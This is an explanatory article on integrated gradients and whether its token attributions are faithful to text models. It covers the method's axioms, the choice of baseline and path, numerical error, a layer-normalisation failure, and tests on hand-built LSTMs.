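# Whether integrated gradients is faithful to model behaviour on text

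## What integrated gradients computes on text, and what faithfulness means

Integrated gradients (IG) scores how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. On text, it gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a number called an attribution. A positive attribution should mean that the token pushed the output up, and a negative one that it pushed the output down. Software usually displays the attributions as a heat-map, with each word shaded according to its score.

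Researchers still use integrated gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) includes it among the representative methods compared on Llama and Mistral, two families of open language models. Whether its scores identify the words a model really used is a separate question, and answering it requires being clear about what the scores are.

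### From tokens to a score

A text classifier assigns a label to a passage, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It splits the passage into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned in training. The rest of the network turns the sequence of embeddings into a raw score for a class, called the logit, and a final function converts the logit into a probability.

A gradient measures how much the score changes when the input changes slightly. Words are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so gradient methods for text work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The network can compute a score for the vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad", even though no word has that embedding.

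Knowing which tokens influenced a prediction can help people find bias in a model. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a classifier to detect toxic comments. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085, and IG attributed most of the first score to the word "gay". Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the example of a hiring model for which the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" turns out to be important. They point out that a fairness metric can only measure an attribute somebody thought of in advance, whereas word scores might expose a bias nobody was looking for, an advantage that depends on the scores being correct.

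### The formula

The gradient at the input describes the model at a single point. IG instead collects gradients along a straight line that runs from a baseline, an input standing for missing information, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model output being explained, $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The fraction is the partial derivative of the output with respect to the $i$-th number in the input. IG averages this derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the change in that number from the baseline to the input.

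On text, $x$ is all the embeddings laid end to end, so $i$ picks out one coordinate of one token's embedding. Adding up the values for all coordinates of a token gives the token's score. A computer also has to replace the integral with a sum. With both changes the formula becomes

$$s_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_t}F\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, $x_t$ is its embedding, $x'_t$ is the baseline vector in the same position, $m$ is the number of steps, $k$ counts them, and $\nabla_{x_t}F$ is the vector of partial derivatives with respect to that embedding. The dot product does the adding over coordinates. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, whose output was highly nonlinear.

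"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends zero vectors as the baseline for text. It acknowledges that this input corresponds to no real text, but argues that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a word's vector approaches zero as the word becomes less important. Others use the embedding of a mask or padding token. The choice of baseline can change the attributions considerably, as can the path from the baseline to the input.

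A model that generates text has no single label to explain, so researchers usually take the logit of the next token as the output, score the preceding tokens, and repeat this at every generation step, as Huang and Chan do.

### Two worked examples

A network with one input can compute $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and only $x$ has changed, so $x$ should get the credit, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0.

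IG was built to fix this problem, usually called saturation, in which the output has levelled off and gradients vanish even for inputs that mattered. This can easily happen when a classifier's predicted probability is already near 1. For example, one more compliment in a glowing review barely changes a probability of 0.99.

IG averages the slope along the whole line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The finite sum comes close to this if there are enough steps. With the slope at the corner taken as 0, ten steps give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98.

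The second example has two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 only because both inputs are present. Along the line, both inputs equal $\alpha$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so it also equals $\alpha$, and its average from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The same holds for $x_2$, so IG gives each input 1/2. Occlusion sets one input to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Setting either input to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each input 1.

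Both answers are correct. Occlusion measures how much the output would drop if one input alone were removed, while IG divides the total change in output among the inputs. Such cases are common in language because words modify one another. In "not bad", for example, neither word has its effect without the other.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule by expanding the model's output around the baseline into terms that involve one input and joint terms that involve several. Occlusion credits every input in a joint term with the whole term. IG splits the term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, so for $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) the first input gets 2/3 and the second 1/3.

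Deng and colleagues give the example of a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 for a book, plus 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present. With all three present, the score is 5. Occlusion credits the book with 5 and the desk and lamp with 2 each, which makes 9. IG credits the book with 3⅔ and the others with ⅔ each, which makes 5. Deng and colleagues count this in IG's favour because they hold that the shares of a joint effect should add up to that effect. Occlusion is still better for finding out how the score changes when the book is removed.

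### The rival methods

Besides occlusion, four alternatives to IG come up again and again in tests on text.

*Gradient norm* is the length of the gradient vector at a token's embedding, so it measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that embedding. *Gradient × input* is the dot product of that gradient with the embedding. *LIME* masks or deletes random subsets of the tokens, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the scores. *Attention weights* determine how a network mixes information from different positions. Madsen and colleagues explain that reading these weights directly as importance, as some people do, is unsafe because earlier parts of the network may already have moved information between positions.

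Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, divide these methods into local and global. A local method describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, while a global method describes a feature's effect compared with a baseline. In their example, a model predicts future capital as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The local scores are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look far more important. But if someone invests 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the final sum and the second only 10,000. Gradient norm is local, while occlusion and IG are global.

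The table gives the scores for the two examples above and for one more, a two-input version of the saturated function.

| Function and input (baseline 0) | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Occlusion | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

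In the last row, the inputs are redundant. Either one is enough to bring the output to 1, as when a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable". Occlusion gives both an attribution of zero, because removing one leaves the other to keep the score unchanged, while IG divides the attribution between them.

Such differences also appear in practice. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and its prediction for one sentence from a film review. Gradient norm ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient × input and LIME ranked it lowest, and IG ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model's predictions depended on names in the reviews could not tell from these rankings whether that was true.

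### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose between methods by listing properties that any attribution should have.

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom, often called "dummy", gives a score of zero to any feature on which the function does not depend.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
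- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output on the input minus the output on the baseline.

IG has all of these properties. It uses only the function's gradient, which does not depend on how the network is implemented. It is linear because derivatives and integrals are linear. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the line, and it also provides a practical check. If the scores do not add up to the change in output, the sum needs more steps. Sensitivity then follows because IG gives zero to every feature that stays at its baseline value, so the one feature that changed receives the whole change in output.

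Unlike integrated gradients, plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the saturated function shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass scores backwards through the network by special rules, violate implementation invariance.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, relies on axioms because it is hard to test whether scores are true to the model. Altering the highest-scored pixels of an image may lower the prediction only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Checking whether the scores land on the object in the picture doesn't settle the question either, since the model may really be using the background. The paper found no test that could separate the effects of altering the data from those of a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. Its axioms were meant to rule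 out a misbehaving attribution method before any experiment began.

They also claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. The first claim is false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the theorem to the economics of cost-sharing, where more demand never lowers the cost. A network's output, however, can fall as an input increases. For such functions, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms, although the original theorem excludes them. The result holds with an extra axiom, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving from the baseline towards the input never lowers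 the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later proved that several other lists of axioms do single out IG.

The mathematics is now fairly sound, but it only establishes which method to use if you want these properties, and not everyone does. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defended IG in a forum post called *Interpretability*. One commenter wrote that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want", and the reply was that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions. Even people who accept the axioms need a further step to reach faithfulness, and a later theorem shows that completeness and linearity guarantee little about a model's behaviour.

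### Faithfulness and plausibility

The field's standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the dangerous case is one that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

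An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions because they trust the nicer-looking ones, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did.

This distinction affects how one reads the original evidence for IG on text. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a translation system, it gave most of the credit for the German "morgen" to "morning". They observed that the results made intuitive sense, which is evidence of plausibility. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, IG picked out "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as a person would expect, but it also picked out the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.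 They took this to be an undesirable correlation that the model had learned. They may well have been right, but a fault in the attribution could have produced the same result.

Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "reasoning process" is a vague phrase, and they find that researchers fill it in with assumptions. Two of these are important for IG. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Implementation invariance fits this assumption exactly. But if two networks can reach identical outputs by different reasoning, IG still gives them the same attributions. It can then be faithful to a model's behaviour, meaning how outputs depend on inputs, but not to its inner workings. The second assumption is that different parts of the input contribute independently, so that a heat-map can represent them. The product $x_1 x_2$ violates this assumption,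 which is why two reasonable methods gave different scores for it.

More recent definitions replace "reasoning" with something measurable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the scores to predict the effects of specified interventions, such as masking a token, within a stated tolerance. It also requires that training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Under this definition, a method can be faithful for some interventions but not others.

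Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task, rather than as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so somebody will always find an input on which it is wrong. They suggest that a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering.

### The missing answer key

Grading a set of attributions requires knowing which tokens the model used, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained network. People cannot work this out by judging the explanations because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Having annotators mark the words that justify the correct label does not help either, because their marks show how a person would decide. The model may have reached that label using different words, and its wrong predictions need explaining too.

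Researchers have tried substitutes for the missing ground truth. Bastings and colleagues list human reasoning, gradient information, changes in the predicted probability when words are removed, and simpler surrogate models, and they note that these led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use. The conflict is unsurprising because each substitute defines importance differently. For instance, a test that removes one word at a time will tend to favour occlusion.

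The alternative is to design a test in which the answer is known beforehand. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), Hao set the weights of LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time, by hand so that they solved simple tasks by a known procedure. Bastings and colleagues kept trained models and real datasets, but added examples in which special tokens determined the label. To check that the model had learned to rely on those tokens, they tested it on new examples of this kind. It scored close to 100%, while a model trained on the original data did no better than chance.

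In such a test, the ground truth is the set of tokens that determine the output. The experimenter knows what the model is doing without having to delete any text, so if the highest scores go to other tokens, the attribution method is wrong. This removes the ambiguity that led Sundararajan and colleagues to use axioms, which was whether an unexpected attribution came from the model, the altered text or the attribution method.

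## How the baseline, the path and the score reduction change the result

To run integrated gradients on text, a researcher must choose a baseline, a path, a number of steps, an output to explain and a way to reduce each token's vector to one score. Bastings and colleagues ran eight configurations on the same models, varying the output (logits or probabilities), the baseline (zero vectors or mask tokens) and the number of steps (100 or 1,000). They found that such details can change a method's accuracy significantly. Results published as "IG" may therefore come from quite different calculations.

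### The baseline

Because of completeness, the baseline determines how much change in output is divided among the tokens. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the baseline scores 0.5, the token attributions sum to 0.4. If it scores 0.95, they sum to −0.05, even though the review is strongly positive.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. This suits an image model with a thousand classes better than a classifier with two labels, where a near-zero probability of "positive" means the model confidently predicts "negative". In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (2024), Makino, Asazuma and colleagues instead chose the baseline vector that spread a model's output most evenly over the classes.

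IG also multiplies by the difference between the token and its baseline, $x_t - x'_t$, so a token identical to its baseline scores zero however much the model relies on it. *LIG* (2026) applies IG inside the layers of a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and most current language models). When it used a token's own input as the baseline, the token's contribution to itself was zero by definition. One of the paper's remedies is to estimate the missing value from a run with zero vectors.

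The original baseline for text is the zero vector. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in IG's scores on a question-answering example and suggests that the zero baseline was the main reason. The lack of a pattern is only weak evidence that the scores are unfaithful, since a faithful explanation need not have one.

The padding token fills out short texts to a common length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that training never adjusts the token's embedding, so it could lie very close to some words and far from others. A word that happened to be close would get a small multiplier for no good reason.

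BERT and its relatives learn by predicting words hidden behind a mask token, so the mask more plausibly represents missing information. But this training hides only part of each passage, so an input made entirely of masks is still unusual. GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, has no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* can use a mask token because its model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked positions throughout a text.

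Two other possible baselines are the token for unknown words and the average embedding. The unknown-word token may carry a meaning, such as "a rare word stood here". The average embedding lies at the centre of the vocabulary's embeddings, but no text contains it. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes zero, mask, padding and average baselines for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. All four leave the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text unchanged, so those tokens score zero and the words share the entire output difference.

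### The path

The straight line from a baseline embedding to a word embedding passes through points that don't correspond to any word. Halfway from the baseline to "the movie was good!", for example, each position holds the average of a word embedding and a baseline embedding. The model wasn't trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it processes real text. A mask baseline has the same problem, because in training each position holds either a mask or a word, never a mixture of the two.

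*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) proposes DIG, a method whose path for each word stays closer to real words.

1. Starting from the word's embedding, it searches the nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an "anchor" word. One version picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step, and the other picks the anchor with the most coordinates already between the word and the baseline.
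2. It keeps those coordinates and replaces the rest with values slightly closer to the baseline than the word's own. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path.
3. It repeats the search from the anchor until it has enough points, usually 30.
4. At each point it multiplies the gradient by the change in each coordinate up to the next point, and adds up the products.

Sanyal and Ren tested this on three sentiment datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They blanked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell. On short film reviews with DistilBERT, the change was −0.950 for IG and −1.259 for the better version of DIG. The average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 with IG to 0.227 with DIG. They report that DIG beat the other methods in eight of nine combinations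 of model and dataset.

It is less clear that closeness to real words caused DIG's gain over IG. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-probability change on long film reviews was −0.834, against −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of DIG, so the careful search for anchors accounted for little of the gain. They also found only a weak average correlation, 0.32, between closeness and performance, calculated from just three methods in each setting. People preferred DIG's highlights to IG's, but that is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

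Enguehard saw a different problem with IG changing all the words at once, which is that the blended sentence may mean something else entirely. Enguehard's Sequential IG (SIG) changes one word at a time. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original sentence with only that word masked. SIG runs IG along the line from $\bar{x}^i$ to the full sentence and sums the result over the word's coordinates. After doing this for every word, it divides all the scores by a common factor.

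The table gives Enguehard's results on short film reviews. Each number is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-scored 20% of words, so higher is better.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| DIG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
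| SIG | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Using the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline improved IG more than switching from IG to DIG did. With the mask baseline, IG beat DIG on 26 of the 27 results that Enguehard reports across models, datasets and measures. This undermines the case for discretized paths, since much of DIG's earlier advantage seems to have come from comparing it with IG on a poor baseline.

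SIG's lead has a simpler explanation than its path. Completeness applies to each word separately, so before the final division

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i),$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of word $i$. The right-hand side is the output with the word minus the output with the word masked, which is occlusion. Apart from numerical error, SIG therefore ranks words exactly as occlusion with a mask token does, and it inherits occlusion's blind spot for redundant words such as "dreadful" and "unwatchable". Tests that remove words therefore tend to favour it, as they do occlusion. Enguehard compared SIG with five methods, but occlusion was not among them. SIG is also expensive, taking about five days to score 2,000 long reviews with BERT on one graphics card. Occlusion needs one run of the model per word, plus one for the full sentence, and no gradients.

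Researchers have continued to alter the path. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, use another non-linear path whose points lie near real words, and report better scores than existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a straight path between the network's internal activations, from those without a prompt to those with it. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that, in tests on large language models, averaging gradients along a path from zero vectors gave worse attributions than using the gradient at the input, and took much more computation. It explains the worse attributions by the off-distribution part of the path.

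### The number of steps and saturation

Makino and colleagues used the completeness check to measure numerical error. They calculated the gap between the summed scores and $F(x) - F(x')$ as a percentage of $F(x) - F(x')$. They measured this error for BERT and RoBERTa on three classification datasets, with 100 texts for each pair of model and dataset.

For the large version of BERT on news articles, the error came within 5% for more than 60 texts by 100 steps and for 98 texts by 1,000. But some errors were still above 700% at 5,000 steps. The error also did not always fall as steps increased. For one text, it was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870.

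Their explanation is that the gradient is close to zero along most of the path and changes sharply in a few places. The sum leaves out a narrow spike if no step lands on it, and may count the spike as wider than it is if one does. The spikes are in different places for different texts, so Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps for each text until the error settles, rather than using one number for a whole dataset. Since the error is a percentage, it can also look very large when the input and the baseline have nearly the same output.

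A small gap doesn't make the attributions better in other respects. When Sanyal and Ren raised IG from 30 to 300 steps, the gap fell from 3.4% to 0.7%, but the log-probability change barely moved, from −0.950 to −0.940. A bad baseline or path can still pass this check, which detects errors in the arithmetic.

Integrated gradients can give a lot of weight to uninformative gradients even when the integral is computed accurately. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues divided the path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, this happened on average 28% of the way along. The remaining 72%, the saturated part, accounted for only 10% of the output's change, but its attribution vector was about 2.5 times as long as the one from the first part.

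This is compatible with completeness, which only requires the saturated part's attributions to add up to 10% of the change, so individual pixels can still get large positive and negative values that cancel. IG was meant to overcome saturation, but here the saturated part of the path dominated the result. Miglani and colleagues then removed pixels in order of their scores. Scores from the first part of the path ranked the pixels best, followed by scores from the full path and then those from the saturated part. The same order held for two other image models.

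Later work on images tries to do less of the calculation where the output barely changes along the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part where the output changes quickly, and *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the baseline. Miglani and colleagues did not test text models, so their ratios may not carry over to text, but they suggest plotting the output along the path, which works for any model.

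### Logit or probability

For a classifier with a single logit $f$ and probability $p = \sigma(f)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that converts one into the other, the gradients are related by

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

At a single input, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every token, so gradient norm and gradient × input rank the tokens identically for logits and probabilities. For IG, the factor varies along the path. It is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so IG on probabilities gives more weight to the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5 and can rank the tokens differently from IG on logits.

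With several classes, the probability also depends on the other logits. If the word "film" raises the logits for "positive" and "negative" equally, it favours neither label, but IG on the positive logit still gives it credit, while IG on the probability doesn't. Using the probability can also reduce the influence of saturated regions, but Miglani and colleagues warn that this works only when the output is near 1, and that using the probability when it is lower may amplify the gradients.

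### From a vector to one score

Summing a token's values over its coordinates preserves both the sign and completeness. Taking their mean divides every token's sum by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. A norm discards the signs, which can reverse the ranking.

Suppose one token has attributions of 3 and −3 on its two coordinates, and another has 1 and 1. The sums are 0 and 2, so the second token ranks higher. Adding absolute values gives 6 and 2, and the Euclidean length gives about 4.2 and 1.4, so both norms rank the first token higher. The sum measures a token's net contribution, while the norms also count effects that cancel out in the sum.

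Papers differ in how they reduce the scores. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) sums the signed scores over the coordinates, then converts the token scores to absolute shares. *Jacobian Scopes* takes a norm, so its poor results for IG do not directly test the standard sum. *Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) uses absolute values to score phrases as well as words. For "Frenetic but not really funny", which a model classed as negative, "not really funny" gets 0.454 and "Frenetic but" gets 0.407. These scores measure importance, so a separate sign is needed to show direction.

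For plain gradients, the score reduction matters more. The mean of a gradient's coordinates measures the response to shifting all coordinates by the same amount, a direction with no special meaning in embedding space. The gradient norm measures the response to a shift in the direction that changes the output fastest.

### A failure caused by layer normalisation

Some combinations of these choices make IG break down numerically. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales a vector $z$ to a standard size:

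$$\mathrm{LN}(z)_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose this is the first operation on each token's vector, and the rest of the network receives only the result. Doubling $z$ then leaves the output almost unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, $F(cz)$ would equal $F(z)$ for every positive $c$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ would give

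$$z \cdot \nabla F(z) = 0.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so their dot product, gradient × input, is zero. For a small positive $\varepsilon$, it equals the value of gradient × input on the normalised vector, multiplied by $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved this relation. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, the factor is about one in a trillion.

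IG with a zero baseline has the same problem. Every point on its path is $\alpha x$, a shrunken copy of the input, so the gradient at each step is nearly perpendicular to $x$ and each term in the sum is close to zero. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved in *LibraGrad* that, for any fixed number of steps, the sum for the normalisation tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

Completeness still holds, so the exact integral is nonzero. Nearly all the change in output occurs before $\alpha$ reaches a few multiples of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\sigma$, which is about a millionth in this example. With 1,000 steps, the first gradient is taken at $\alpha = 0.001$, after nearly all the change has occurred. If the output is a linear function of the normalised vector, the sum recovers only about 1.2 millionths of the true total. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces the error. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$,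 100 steps recover about a tenth of the total.

The ranking then depends on small residues. Some come from $\varepsilon$, which favours vectors with low variance, and others come from rounding. Readers cannot see this in a heat-map if the software gives the darkest shade to the largest score, however small that score is.

The derivation holds only if the path shrinks the full sum that enters the normalisation. BERT adds a word embedding $w$ to $q$, the sum of the vectors for the word's position and text segment, and normalises $w + q$. If the path shrinks the whole sum, zero-baseline IG fails. If it shrinks only $w$, the direction of $\alpha w + q$ changes gradually, and an ordinary number of steps may be enough. Gradient × input on $w$ is also not forced to zero in this case. But because the gradient is nearly perpendicular to $w + q$, the word's score is almost exactly the negative of the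 score for its position and segment, which is an odd thing for a word's importance to depend on.

Many later transformers fail the condition in another way, because they normalise a copy of the vector and a residual connection then adds back the original. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies this connection as a reason that a full transformer's output still depends on the scale of its input despite layer normalisation. It also found that a trained model's attention output was much larger than the vector it was added to, which reduced the effect, so the argument may still hold approximately in some networks.

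Comparing the summed scores with the output difference reveals the failure. Suppose that $F(x) = 3$ and $F(0) = 0$. In the linear example with 1,000 steps, the scores add up to about 0.0000036 instead of 3, a gap of almost 100%. Doubling the steps raises the total only to about 0.000014. A gap that stays near 100% as the steps increase suggests that they are skipping the part of the path where the output changes. In that case, a different baseline or a path over the word embeddings alone is more useful than more steps.

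Ali and colleagues made a similar comparison for gradient × input on two trained transformers, using embeddings that already included position information. The summed scores matched the outputs poorly, and on an image task the two were almost anticorrelated. The scores still ranked words informatively. When the researchers restored the words of long film reviews in order of score, gradient × input reached 0.920 on their measure of how quickly the correct prediction returned, against 0.673 for a random order. Treating the attention weights and the normalisation's denominator as constants when computing gradients raised this to 0.939. However, the method is then no longer implementation invariant, because the scores depend on which parts of the calculation the programmer holds constant.

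## Tests on networks whose weights were set by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients (IG), on four LSTMs with hand-set weights and concluded that all five failed to produce the expected explanations. IG's results varied widely across the networks.

### Three tasks and four networks

The networks solve three small tasks perfectly.

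- **Counting.** Given a string of a's and b's, decide whether it has more a's than b's. Every a counts in favour and every b counts against.
- **Subsequences.** Given a string of a's, b's, c's and d's, decide whether it contains ab, bc, cd or dc. The two letters must come in that order, but others may stand between them, so "adb" contains ab.
- **Brackets.** Given an unfinished string of round and square brackets, predict the next closing bracket. After "([" it is "]", and after "([]" it is ")". The answer depends on the last opening bracket that is still unclosed.

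At each symbol of the string, an LSTM updates a memory $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is new content from the current symbol, and $h_t$ is what the LSTM passes on. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and control, respectively, how much old memory the LSTM keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on. Hao opens or shuts gates by feeding them the constant 50. The gate's function turns 50 into a number that differs from 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the gate is effectively open.

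Two of the four networks use the memory as a set of counters, one to solve the counting task and the other to solve the subsequence task. A third network also solves the subsequence task, but as a finite-state machine, a procedure with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them at each letter. Its state only has to record which letters have appeared and whether one of the four pairs is complete. The bracket network keeps a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed. Each opening bracket is added to the stack and each closing bracket removes one, so the top item determines the next closing bracket.

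### The counting network

The counting network uses a single memory cell with all its gates open. It reads each letter as a vector with a 1 in that letter's position and 0s elsewhere. Each *a* adds $\tanh(u)$ to the memory and each *b* subtracts the same amount, where $u$ is a weight that Hao set to 0.5. The final score for "more *a*'s" is the $\tanh$ of the memory, which is positive exactly when the *a*'s outnumber the *b*'s.

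For the string aaabb, the memory ends at $3\tanh(0.5) - 2\tanh(0.5) = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$, and the output is $\tanh(0.46) \approx 0.43$. With zero vectors as the baseline, IG multiplies every letter's vector by $\alpha$ and lets $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1. At each point three a's add $\tanh(0.5\alpha)$ and two b's subtract it, so the output is

$$F(\alpha) = \tanh(\tanh(0.5\alpha)).$$

Strengthening all five letters together changes the output at the rate $F'(\alpha)$. Each a contributes the same rate $r$ to this and each b contributes $-r$, so $3r - 2r = F'(\alpha)$ and $r = F'(\alpha)$. Averaging $r$ over the path gives

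$$\int_0^1 F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = F(1) - F(0) = \tanh(\tanh 0.5) \approx 0.43.$$

Each a therefore gets +0.43 and each b gets −0.43. The five scores add up to 0.43, as completeness requires. A faithful method should give these scores here, because the network treats all a's alike and each b cancels one a.

Gradient × input also gets the pattern right, with +0.32 and −0.32, but its scores do not add up to the output. Occlusion makes the two letters look unequal. Removing an a lowers the output from 0.43 to 0, so an a scores +0.43, while removing a b raises it to 0.73, so a b scores only −0.30. The difference comes from the final hyperbolic tangent, which flattens as the memory grows.

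IG's scores are still hard to compare between strings. If the a's outnumber the b's by $k$, the same argument shows that each a has a score of $\tanh(k\tanh 0.5)/k$. Each a in a string of ten a's has a score of only about 0.10, although it adds exactly as much to the memory as an a in aaabb. The score is lower because the output cannot exceed 1 and IG divides it among more letters.

### Same labels, different heat-maps

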